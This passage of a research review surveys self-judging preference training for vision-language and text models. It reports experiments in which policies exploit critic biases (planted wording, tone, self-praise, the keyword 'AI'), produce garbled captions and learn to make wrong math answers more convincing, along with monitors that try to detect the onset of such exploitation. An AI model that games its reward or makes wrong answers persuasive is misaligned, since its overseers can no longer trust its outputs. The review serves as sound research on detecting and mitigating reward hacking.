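$$R(s) = \lambda\,R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\,R_T(s)$$

Here $R_T$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the sentence, and $R_I$ is 100 times the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the image and the sentence, or zero if the similarity is negative. The weight λ is 0.9. An answer's score is the sum over its sentences, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair. Each round resets the reference and uses the same set of about 13,000 images and prompts.

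CSR is therefore only partly self-judging, because CLIP stays frozen and its score gets nine-tenths of the nominal weight. As printed, the formula would give CLIP's score nearly all the influence. For example, a 20-token sentence with a probability of 0.7 for each token gets an $R_T$ of 0.0008, while a cosine similarity of 0.3 gives an $R_I$ of 30. The reported rewards average about 0.5, so the code presumably scales the two terms differently.

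*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* reports five rounds on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

| After round | 7B: CHAIRs | 7B: CHAIRi | 7B: length | 13B: CHAIRs | 13B: CHAIRi | 13B: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 14.9 | 89.0 | 48.3 | 14.1 | 89.7 |
| 1 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 80.6 | 36.0 | 9.0 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 6.1 | 82.6 | 36.0 | 7.8 | 105.0 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 83.3 | 28.0 | 7.3 | 107.8 |
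| 4 | 19.0 | 5.9 | 81.3 | 27.4 | 7.4 | 112.3 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 82.1 | 28.0 | 7.3 | 102.4 |

The share of captions with an invented object fell by more than half in the smaller model, and nearly three-quarters of that drop came in the first round. Shorter captions can't explain the result in the larger model, because its captions got longer. Most other tests hardly changed after the first round. Across all 12 measures, the 7B model's average rose from 66.6 to 71.0 after one round and 72.4 after five, and the two CHAIR scores account for 58% of that gain.

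Plain self-judging did surprisingly well in the same comparison. When the 7B model chose between two of its own answers, its CHAIRs score fell from 48.8 to 24.0, close to the 21.0 that CSR reached after three rounds. The gap was wider for the 13B model, which scored 37.0 with self-judging and 28.0 with CSR. If the critic had consistently rewarded invented objects, these scores should have risen.

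CHAIR may, however, miss filler. The self-judging model's published caption of a city bus includes the claim that public transport "plays a crucial role in the daily lives of city dwellers", which names no object that CHAIR could mark as invented. Scores on the model-graded LLaVA-in-the-Wild fell from 63.4 to 61.2 under plain self-judging and rose to 71.1 under CSR. CSR's captions also contain filler, such as a zoo visit that is "a memorable and educational experience for the child". Without a coverage score, it is hard to rule out that the captions simply named fewer objects.

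The similarity score also introduces errors. It compares two summary vectors, so it can be high for a sentence that names the right kind of scene but gets a count or relation wrong. It would probably distinguish a train from a bus easily but hardly distinguish four train cars from six. CLIP scores each sentence alone, so the score can't show whether "it" in the second sentence refers to the right thing. Neither term can be negative, so adding a sentence never lowers an answer's total. This favours answers with more sentences, although only the 13B model's captions became longer.

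A less obvious problem is that Zhou, Fan and colleagues chose a CLIP model whose vision encoder matches the one inside LLaVA-1.5. If that encoder loses a detail, neither the policy nor the critic has access to it, so the critic can't detect when a response omits it. The paper's proof that an image score helps doesn't cover such cases. It assumes unlimited data, under which the CLIP vectors recover the signal that images and text share, and it analyses only a single round.

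The scores at different values of λ suggest that CLIP is a poor critic by itself. Averaged over the same 12 measures, the 7B model scored 68.5 with only its own probability, 69.3 at λ = 0.1, 70.8 at 0.5 and 72.1 at 0.9. With CLIP alone it scored 67.5, barely above the untrained model. These figures may come from different numbers of rounds, since the full method's score in the ablation matches round five rather than round three. Still, a small weight on the policy's own probability seems to matter a good deal. It may rule out odd sentences that match the picture well but the policy would rarely write.

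SIMA (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also builds preference pairs from an image model's own answers. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in which SIMA lowered CHAIRs from 49.0 to 40.9. Coverage of real objects on AMBER also fell, from 49.6% to 47.4%, as did the MM-Vet score, by about a point.

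### Checking captions against a list of events

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning*, used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of the policy. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model that processes video with sound, writes two captions of a video. Without access to the video, GPT-3.5 compares each caption with a list of "atomic events", such as a diver swimming near a whale shark. It counts the listed events that the caption omits and the events that the caption gets wrong or adds, and divides each count by the length of the list. If a caption omits five of 34 listed events and invents four, its total error rate is 9/34, or 26%.

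The list's quality depends on the caption it comes from, and a true detail that the list omits counts as an invention. For the training videos, GPT-4o wrote most of the captions with help from two audio models, and people corrected about 1,500 of them. The 483 test videos have human-written captions, which makes the test more trustworthy than the training signal.

Each round selects pairs with a clear difference in error rate, runs 1,000 steps of DPO and resets the reference model. It also merges the LoRA module (a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the main model stays fixed) into the model and starts a new one. A further loss term trains the policy to imitate the reference captions, providing an anchor that stays fixed when the DPO reference model changes.

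Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *video-SALMONN 2*, repeated the work with a revised model and training recipe.

| Model | Events missed | Events invented or wrong | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, before DPO | 26.7% | 26.9% | 53.6% |
| 2024, final | 6.9% | 6.8% | 13.7% |
| 2025, original visual model | 23.3% | 27.4% | 50.7% |
| 2025, after round 1 | 13.8% | 19.9% | 33.7% |
| 2025, after round 6 | 10.0% | 12.9% | 22.9% |

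In the 2025 version, rounds two to six removed another 10.8 percentage points of error, about a third of what remained after the first round. Later rounds helped more here than in EACO or CSR. The earlier drop from 50.7% to 33.7% came from both supervised training with sound and the first round of DPO.

GPT-3.5 both picks the training pairs and grades the test, so the policy could have learned GPT-3.5's quirks. Three checks in the 2025 paper suggest that the captions do contain more correct information. With GPT-3.5 still grading, replacing it as the training critic with the much smaller Qwen3-4B gave the same total error after one round, 33.7%. Human judges compared 180 pairs of captions from four models, and the resulting Elo ratings imply that they would prefer the final model's captions to the original visual model's about 73% of the time. GPT-4o answered 65.9% of questions on the Video-MME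 benchmark correctly from the policy's captions alone, compared with 64.3% from its own captions.

Better captions did not make the model better at answering questions. On two benchmarks that use only the picture, its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 83.0% and from 69.2% to 68.0%. It gained 4.5 points on Video-MME, but sound helps on that benchmark and the original visual model had no audio input.

### Garbled captions after several rounds

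The critic checks events and, when choosing pairs, repetition, but not whether a caption reads like normal language. In 2024, Tang and colleagues measured how often captions contained certain unnatural patterns. They found none before DPO or after the first two rounds. The rate was between 0.9% and 2.9% after rounds three through six, then rose to 12.0% after round seven.

An experiment that stopped after two rounds would have found nothing wrong. These figures come from the version with the reference-caption term. Plain DPO reduced the error rate fastest at first, but garbled text became frequent sooner than with the term. After five rounds of plain DPO, one caption opens with broken headings and switches into Chinese mid-phrase, then describes the right scenes, including a bridge in Japan that looks steeper than it is.

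That caption shows why the critic couldn't stop the decline. GPT-3.5 can find "a bridge in Japan" in a garbled paragraph as easily as in a clean one, so garbling didn't lower the policy's score. Tang and colleagues note that benchmark performance sometimes stayed high after unnatural patterns appeared. Repetition, by contrast, fell from 36.0% of the text before DPO to 1.4% in the final model, after training that selected against it.

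To repair the model, the researchers used a method they call rebirth tuning, which discards the damaged weights but keeps what the model learned about captioning. They stopped after six rounds, had that model caption a large number of videos, and removed captions with unnatural patterns. They then trained an earlier copy of the model, from before any DPO, to imitate the remaining 180,000 captions. Accuracy on short Video-MME clips had fallen from 67.2% in the original visual model to 65.3%. It recovered to 67.6% after the retraining, helped by question-answering data in the new training set. One more round of DPO then reduced the error rate substantially, whereas further rounds on the old model had nearly stopped helping.

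After the repair, Tang and colleagues found no unnatural patterns, but both the filter and the test search for known patterns, so they could have missed others. The two sample captions published from the final model contain no broken headings, but they contain sentences about how "seamlessly" the sound and pictures fit together. These sentences describe no event, so checking captions against a list of events gives no reason to remove them.

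The 2025 version leaves out rebirth tuning and cuts the learning rate to a tenth after the third round. The 2024 version used the reference-caption term to prevent meaningless sentences, but the 2025 version uses it to keep training from stalling. Garbled text may have become rare, and the human preference for the final captions suggests it wasn't common, but no one has published a rate.

A critic that uses ground truth catches errors only in what it compares with that ground truth, and errors can move to what it doesn't check. Wang and Lai (2026) show this in *CLOSE* without any training. Their system checks each object as a model writes a caption and, if it rejects the object, backs up and blocks the word. When they checked only the objects on AMBER's official list, Qwen3-VL-8B stopped inventing objects on that list, but the number of invented objects outside it rose from 153 to 210 over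 500 images. A score based on the official list would have been perfect, even though the captions still contained two-thirds as many invented objects as before. When another model was blocked from writing "bowl", it wrote "bowel" instead.

### Recognising an invention and avoiding it

The case for self-judging depends on models being better at spotting errors than at avoiding them. In one example from Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on a wall that had none, then correctly answered "No" when asked if there was a clock. They asked the same question about every invented object in captions of 500 images. Deleting the objects for which the model answered "No" reduced CHAIRs from 49.0 to 36.0 and CHAIRi from 14.3 to 9.3. The drop in CHAIRi implies that the model answered "No" for about 39% of the objects it had invented.

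This test asked only about invented objects, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored a perfect zero. Wang and Lai also asked about real objects and found that the models can tell the two apart to a large extent. In about 90% to 95% of cases, a randomly chosen real object received a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen invented one. But the models still said "yes" to 38% to 56% of the objects they had invented, with probabilities that overlapped those of real objects.

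Chen and colleagues built a training loop called OSCAR on this ability. The policy writes a caption one sentence at a time, and a tree search explores alternative continuations. Each sentence's score is the probability that the model answers "No" when asked whether the sentence mentions absent objects. A completed caption's score is the model's own rating of its fluency, consistency and lack of repetition, or zero if the caption names any object missing from the image's human annotations. DPO then trains the policy on the best and worst paths through the tree, and the reference model is reset each round.

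| After round | 7B: CHAIRs | 7B: coverage | 7B: MM-Vet | 7B: POPE | 13B: CHAIRs | 13B: coverage | 13B: MM-Vet | 13B: POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 32.5 | 85.9 | 44.8 | 50.9 | 37.6 | 86.7 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 32.9 | 86.0 | 16.4 | 45.8 | 37.4 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 45.4 | 33.8 | 86.1 | 7.8 | 48.7 | 35.6 | 87.2 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 45.7 | 34.6 | 86.2 | 5.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 87.3 |

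*Coverage is measured on AMBER.*

The loss of three or four points in coverage is too small to explain the large fall in CHAIRs. But OSCAR combines self-judging with a training reward that contains a close copy of the test. Its check on completed captions uses a synonym list to map words to the same 80 object types as CHAIR. In a one-round ablation, CHAIRs fell only from 49.0 to 45.6 with the model's own sentence checks and the tree search. It fell to 44.0 with the annotation-gated reward and the search, and to 32.0 with all three. Self-judging without the annotation-gated reward achieved about a fifth of the full reduction.

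In Chen and colleagues' work, the 7B model's CHAIRs fell by 17.0, 3.4 and 1.0 points in successive rounds, and the 13B model's by 28.4, 8.6 and 2.4. These gains shrink faster than would normally be expected from the virtuous cycle the paper describes, in which a better model produces better training pairs.

Progress should slow once the model has learned to avoid the errors it can already detect. Suppose a model describes 100 objects that aren't there and, when asked, classifies 39 of them as false. If training removes those 39, the model will still classify the other 61 as real, so asking again will catch none of them. OSCAR's final 7B model went past this limit, with a CHAIRs of 27.6, lower than the 36.0 it could have reached by removing only the objects it denied at the start. The human annotations are the most likely source of the extra information.

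Nobody has measured whether the difference persists after training. Over three rounds, the 7B model's score on POPE's yes-or-no questions rose by only 0.35 points while CHAIRs fell by 21.4, so the model's writing probably caught up with its ability to recognise objects. Results improved more on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, where the F1 score, which balances missed objects against false ones, rose from 75.5 to 80.2. Neither test includes questions about the specific objects that the trained model still invents.

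Ordinary training doesn't seem to eliminate the difference. Wang and Lai found it in both LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2023, and the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B, but neither model had been through rounds of self-judging. Repeating Wang and Lai's questions on OSCAR's models after each round would show directly how self-judging affects the difference. If the share of invented objects that the model denies fell towards zero while it still affirmed real ones, further rounds would have little left to correct.

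## Experiments that plant a known bias in the critic

In the loops described so far, researchers had to infer a critic's bias from its effects, such as longer answers or garbled captions. When they plant the bias themselves, they know what it is before training starts. They can then count how often the policy's answers show it and compare that count with the count from a run without the planted bias.

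### A small dose of biased labels

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted a bias toward formatting in a critic and then trained policies on its choices with DPO. They deleted every sample that contained bold text or lists from a public set of preference pairs. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or lists and the rejected one was the same answer without them.

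A critic trained without the extra pairs chose the version with a list in 51% of comparisons. That share rose to 71.5% when list pairs made up 0.14% of the training data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. When bold-text pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the critic chose the version with bold text in 88% of comparisons, up from 57.5%.

The next stage closely resembled one round of LLaVA-Critic, with Llama-3-8B as the policy and 59,000 prompts. All four resulting policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model. One of the four had learned from the critic trained without planted pairs, so the planted bias can't explain all the increase. Zhang and colleagues report that methods that keep sampling new answers, including iterative DPO, exploit such biases especially easily, because adding a list is easier than improving the content.

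Critics without a planted bias can have the same effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples in which DPO on labels from an unmodified reward model made answers longer and added bold text and paragraph breaks.

### A critic whose bias has its own score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a critic whose score splits into two known parts. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B marks each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second copy checks only for a favoured feature. The policy trains on

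$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. "Clean" means only that this score contains no planted bonus. Two of the researchers marked answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean critic's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The four planted biases favoured certain words, a rigid three-part format, a warm or polite tone, and self-praise, such as a postscript on how well the answer meets the request. Each bias had one run on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and one on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and the above-average ones are made more probable. The policy wrote new answers throughout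 training, while both copies of the critic stayed frozen.

| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Wording | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
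| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – | – |

*The test is IFBench for VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others. The untrained policy scored 31.7 and 42.8, and training on the clean score alone gave 33.3 and 47.4.*

In the six runs with an onset, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the gap between the biased and clean scores widened. Typically, the biased score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The gap is always half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16% to 24% of answers earn it. Wang and colleagues date the onset to the first step at which the gap reaches a threshold in that range and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature reaches a threshold between 15% and 30%. The table gives the most common result and the full range across 12 combinations of these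 thresholds.

Every policy that exploited a bonus finished below the one trained on the clean score, and self-praise left the policy worse than before training on both tests. But the HealthBench runs with planted wording and tone still ended slightly above the untrained policy. Both would have looked like successes in a before-and-after comparison, which would not have shown most of the improvement lost to the bias.

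Which policy scored higher also depended on the test. On IFBench, which uses fixed rules to check whether responses follow instructions, the self-praising policy scored almost ten points below the clean-trained one. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the habits it had learned may also raise its scores from the model that grades Arena-Hard.

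### Why some biases appear late or never

Self-praise took hold about 400 steps later than tone or wording. To explain the delay, Wang and colleagues divided the odds that a good answer had the favoured feature by the odds that a poor one did, using the first 60 steps. This ratio was close to 1 for wording and tone but only 0.53 and 0.57 for self-praise. When a feature is more common in poor answers, the clean part of the score works against the bonus. The ratios don't match the order of onset exactly, since wording on VerInstruct had the highest ratio (1.09) but only the third-earliest onset, and there were only six runs.

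Changing the size of the bonus changed when the onset came, but the onset still occurred. For wording on HealthBench, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

In the two runs without an onset, the favoured behaviour was probably so rare that the policy never produced it and so never received the bonus. Instruction-following answers seldom end with a blessing, and answers to medical questions seldom use a rigid three-part format. Wang and colleagues offered this explanation as a hypothesis but didn't extend the runs to test it.

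Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, provide good evidence for the same mechanism in critics whose flaws weren't planted. They also used GRPO. The first flaw a policy exploited was usually the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the starting policy produced it and how often the critic wrongly accepted it. The policies exploited no flaws when the researchers hadn't first made the flaws more common. A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the critic is sound, because the same critic could fail with a different policy or different prompts.

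Outside such experiments, nobody has a separate clean score to watch. Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find the onset of exploitation from training logs that showed the answers and the combined score, but not the score's two parts. The better version of their agent was off from the reference steps by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that read a few answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The policy exploited the bias in all six, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

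### How a policy's own habits enter the critic

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, planted the bias in the policy and found that the critic learned it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained "can you". Some answers were helpful and repeatedly mentioned "AI", while others were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

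Given two similar answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But answers containing the keyword were otherwise better, so only the preferred answer contained it in 41.2% of the preference pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When people chose the best and worst answers to 1,000 of the prompts, these figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

A preference pair records which answer was preferred, but not why. So the critic that Hahm and colleagues trained on these pairs learned to reward the keyword "AI" as well as quality, and it chose the version with the keyword in 76.9% of matched comparisons.

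They then trained the policy against this critic with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RLHF method. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%. A single run of DPO on the same pairs gave the same result. The answers also won more comparisons against the starting policy's answers, so the policy was becoming both more helpful and more biased. GPT-4.1 both judged those comparisons and labelled the training pairs.

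Further tests separate the policy's effect from the critic's. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside critics that penalized the keyword "AI", using best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers and the critic keeps one. The share of answers with the keyword still rose with N because those answers were better. When the researchers made answers with and without the keyword equally good, the share didn't rise. They also trained two ordinary models, without the planted habit, against a biased critic. The keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, so the biased critic had much less effect without a policy that wrote better answers when it used the keyword.

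The quality gap in the main experiment is extreme, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar. A milder version seems plausible in image models. If a policy's most accurate captions are also its wordiest, even a critic with no length bias will keep choosing wordy captions.

### Retraining the critic on fresh answers

Retraining the critic between rounds is a common remedy for drift. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested it over four rounds with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters and the critic 70 million, while a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model stood in for human raters. In each round, the gold model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and these labels were used to train the next critic.

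Retraining reduced over-optimization. In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point ended with negative gold scores, but in later rounds gold scores stayed positive at the same distance. The critic's scores also moved closer to the gold model's. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

The two choices that mattered most were the critic's training data and the policy's starting point. Training the critic on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest, and restarting the policy from the original model each round was the safest option. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights over-optimized again in round two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* also found that restarting prevented most amplification,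 though its loop had no critic.

Hahm and colleagues followed this safer method for five rounds, pooling the labels and restarting the policy. Each new round added 2,560 pairs from the previous round's best policy.

| Round | Only the preferred answer has "AI" | Both answers have "AI" | Pairs in the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.1% | 2,110 |
| 2 | 28.5% | 34.4% | 2,190 |
| 3 | 22.5% | 49.7% | 2,300 |
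| 4 | 18.3% | 59.4% | 2,340 |
| 5 | 16.9% | 64.5% | 2,590 |

*The last column is calculated from the percentages and the size of the data set.*

The bias rate rose rapidly towards 100% in each of the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then, both answers mentioned "AI" in most pairs in the data, and such pairs do not train the critic to reward the keyword.

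Retraining diluted the bias without correcting it, since the number of pairs that favour the keyword grew while the number that count against it stayed at about six. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model could mark down answers that exploited the old critic, so new labels contradicted the critic's mistakes. GPT-4.1 was unlikely to mark down the "AI" answers, because they really were better than the alternatives.

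Suppressing the bias also slowed the policy's improvement. In round five, its win rate and bias rate both rose more slowly. Hahm and colleagues found the same trade-off with three critics designed to resist this kind of error. With two, the bias rate peaked at 59% and 67%, but the policy's win rate reached only 64% and 70%. With the third, the win rate passed 90%, but only after every answer contained the keyword.

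Some methods update the critic far more often. For example, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates it at every training step, using the policy's latest answers. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes this approach as a useful response to drift but warns that the policy and critic may converge on a new, less visible form of the same problem.

### Writing penalties while the policy trains

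Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, kept the critic frozen and corrected its score during training. They tried to catch whatever biases the policy found, without planting any. Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for bad habits that the critic seems to reward, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list of penalties and subtracts 0.5 from the score for each match. A penalty stays on the list until no sampled answer triggers it.

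They used a variant of GRPO to train a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on creative writing.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late critic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, critic only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, critic only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

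*"Late" is the average over steps 150 to 200. The counselling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100.*

Without penalties, the critic's score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, the final critic score was lower and the final benchmark score was higher.

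These results depend heavily on GLM 5.2, which wrote the penalties, played the patients and graded both benchmarks. Baldo and colleagues had two other models regrade the counselling conversations, and both gave the penalised policy a similar or larger lead. The team did not have the stories regraded, and no human raters compared the policies.

About half of the late counselling gain came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which rewards natural replies without repeated phrases or templates. The penalties target much the same habits. The score for clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19. The method probably removes formulaic writing, but it also adds GLM 5.2's preferences to the reward, and a flaw that GLM 5.2 doesn't detect or rates as acceptable would get no penalty.

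Baldo and colleagues also tried building the corrections into the critic. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000, each with a preferred answer that triggered no penalty and a rejected one that did. When they trained a policy on the new critic, the benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the unwanted behaviors were mostly different from before. The old and new critics had almost the same accuracy on test pairs (78.5% and 78.6%), so that measure didn't reveal the problem. The preferred answers also had to score in the old critic's top quarter, which may have carried some of its other errors into the new critic.

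### From these experiments to iterative DPO

| Study | Source of the bias | Training method | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Planted in the critic's training pairs | DPO and PPO | Frozen |
| Wang and colleagues | Planted in the critic's score | GRPO | Frozen |
| Hahm and colleagues | Planted in the policy's answers | PPO, one run of DPO, best-of-N | Retrained in the five-round test |
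| Wolf and colleagues | The critic's own errors | PPO | Retrained each round |
| Baldo and colleagues | The critic's own errors | GRPO variant | Frozen with penalties, or retrained once |

All five studies use text, and only Zhang and colleagues cover iterative DPO. The DPO results from Zhang and from Hahm are fairly good evidence that DPO can pass a critic's bias to the policy. The number of GRPO steps before a bias appears can't be converted into rounds of DPO, and a bias that appears under GRPO might take longer to appear, or never appear, in a three-round loop.

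One reason is that the policy can build on a rewarded habit sooner under GRPO than under DPO. GRPO samples from a newly updated policy hundreds of times in a run, so a habit that earns a bonus soon appears more often and earns it again. Three rounds of DPO sample from an updated policy only twice. LLaVA-Critic's loop collects 47,000 answers per round, so a habit that appears once in 100,000 answers would probably not turn up in the first round. One that appears once in 1,000 would turn up about 47 times, and if it always won, the preferred answer would contain it in 0.5% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues biased a critic with similar shares of pairs, though their pairs differed only in formatting, which gave a much clearer signal.

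DPO also treats the size of a bonus differently. In GRPO, a larger bonus pushes the policy harder toward the answer that receives it, relative to the other answers in the group. DPO uses only which answer the critic preferred, not by how much, so a slight bias could matter more in DPO when the policy's answers are close in quality, as they may well be in later rounds.

The retraining results carry over least well, because Hahm and colleagues restarted the policy every round, while many DPO loops continue from the previous round's policy. If that policy says "AI" in every answer, both answers in each new pair will contain the keyword, and even a perfectly retrained critic couldn't choose one without it.

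## The hidden-answer audit: approval rises while accuracy stays flat

Researchers can measure a critic's unknown errors, as well as biases they planted, by using school mathematics questions, because each has one right answer that a program can check. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a self-judging loop on such questions and used an answer key, hidden from the loop, only to measure accuracy. The critic came to approve nearly all of the model's answers, but the model's accuracy did not improve.

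### The loop and its hidden key

The main runs used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then acted as critic. It was given the question, the final answer and the working, and it scored each answer from 0 to 1. Answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as accepted. Each preference pair contained an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question, and DPO trained the model on these pairs.

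Zhou deliberately weakened the policy by switching off its step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-4B answered 21% of questions correctly without reasoning, while the models in the study answered 76% to 88% correctly with it.

On the 1,319 test questions, averaged over three runs with different random seeds, the share of answers the critic accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. After training, the critic's approval rate was 73.5 percentage points higher than the accuracy.

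In a five-round version, again with three seeds but only 128 test questions, approval climbed to about 90% and stayed there, while accuracy changed by 2.4 points, which is within the variation between seeds. Most of the inflation came early, whereas the compounding formula predicts steady growth. One reason may be a shortage of pairs. If a critic accepts each answer independently with 90% probability, about two-thirds of the sets of four contain no rejected answer, and those questions drop out of training.

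Zhou also ran a control that kept the data and training method but replaced the critic with exact match against the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy moved by less than 1 point. In the corresponding run with the critic, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflated approval therefore comes from training on the critic's verdicts, not from DPO alone. Even perfect labels added only 3 points of accuracy in this setup, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the critic than the rise in approval.

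A self-judging critic could approve more answers only because it has become more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers the 4B policy gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterward. The figure rose from 44% to 93% for the 8B policy and from 60% to 89% for the 14B policy. Since the judge was the same throughout, the wrong answers themselves had become more persuasive. Length bias doesn't explain the increase, because the wrong answers that the critic accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before.

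### Why the gap shrinks when the policy is mostly right

The gap between approval and accuracy follows from the critic's two error rates. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the false-positive rate, and $m$ the share of correct answers that the critic rejects. The critic's approval rate is then

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a\,m$$

Suppose the policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. By the end of one of Zhou's runs, the critic accepted 96.5% of correct answers and 90.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, it would accept 193 of the correct answers and 725 of the wrong ones. Its approval rate would be 91.8%, which is 71.8 points above the policy's accuracy of 20%.

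Now suppose the policy gets 800 right and the critic's error rates stay the same. The critic accepts 772 correct answers and 181 wrong ones, so approval is 95.3% and the gap is only 15.3 points. The gap is smaller only because there are fewer wrong answers for the critic to accept.

Since $f$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but when $a$ is the policy's current accuracy, the bound holds for any critic because approval can't exceed 100%. Only how close the gap comes to the bound is informative.

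| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| 8B, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| 4B, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| 4B on TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | – |

*Ceilings and gaps are in percentage points. The ceiling uses accuracy before training.*

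TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, showed no inflation. The gap was negative because the critic rejected more true answers than it accepted false ones. The run with reasoning had a small gap, but the critic still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A gap can be small because the critic judges well or because the policy gives few wrong answers.

Zhou also proposes an early-warning risk score, the starting false-positive rate multiplied by the starting error rate, and says it ranks settings by how badly they will inflate. The results for the four model sizes don't quite match that ranking. The 8B model had the lowest score because its critic began as the strictest, but it ended with the second-largest gap, so a strict critic at the start doesn't guarantee a small gap.

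High accuracy doesn't prevent the problem permanently either. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same kind of problem with reasoning allowed, using a variant of GRPO. The reward was the log-probability that the model, acting as its own critic, would answer "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in a run with the answer key. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions included many claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The drop in accuracy again increased the maximum possible gap between approval and accuracy.

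That experiment is the best counterexample to a pessimistic reading of Zhou's experiment. The model learned a great deal from self-judging before training collapsed, and stopping early would have kept the gain. Showing the critic the true answer in just 1% of its grading prompts also largely prevented the collapse.

### The same wrong answers fooled other critics

To test whether the 4B policy had merely learned one critic's quirks, Zhou gave its answers, without any further training, to critics from two other model families and to two larger Qwen models. If it had, these other critics should have caught the errors.

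| Critic | Wrong answers accepted: before | After | Discrimination: before | After |
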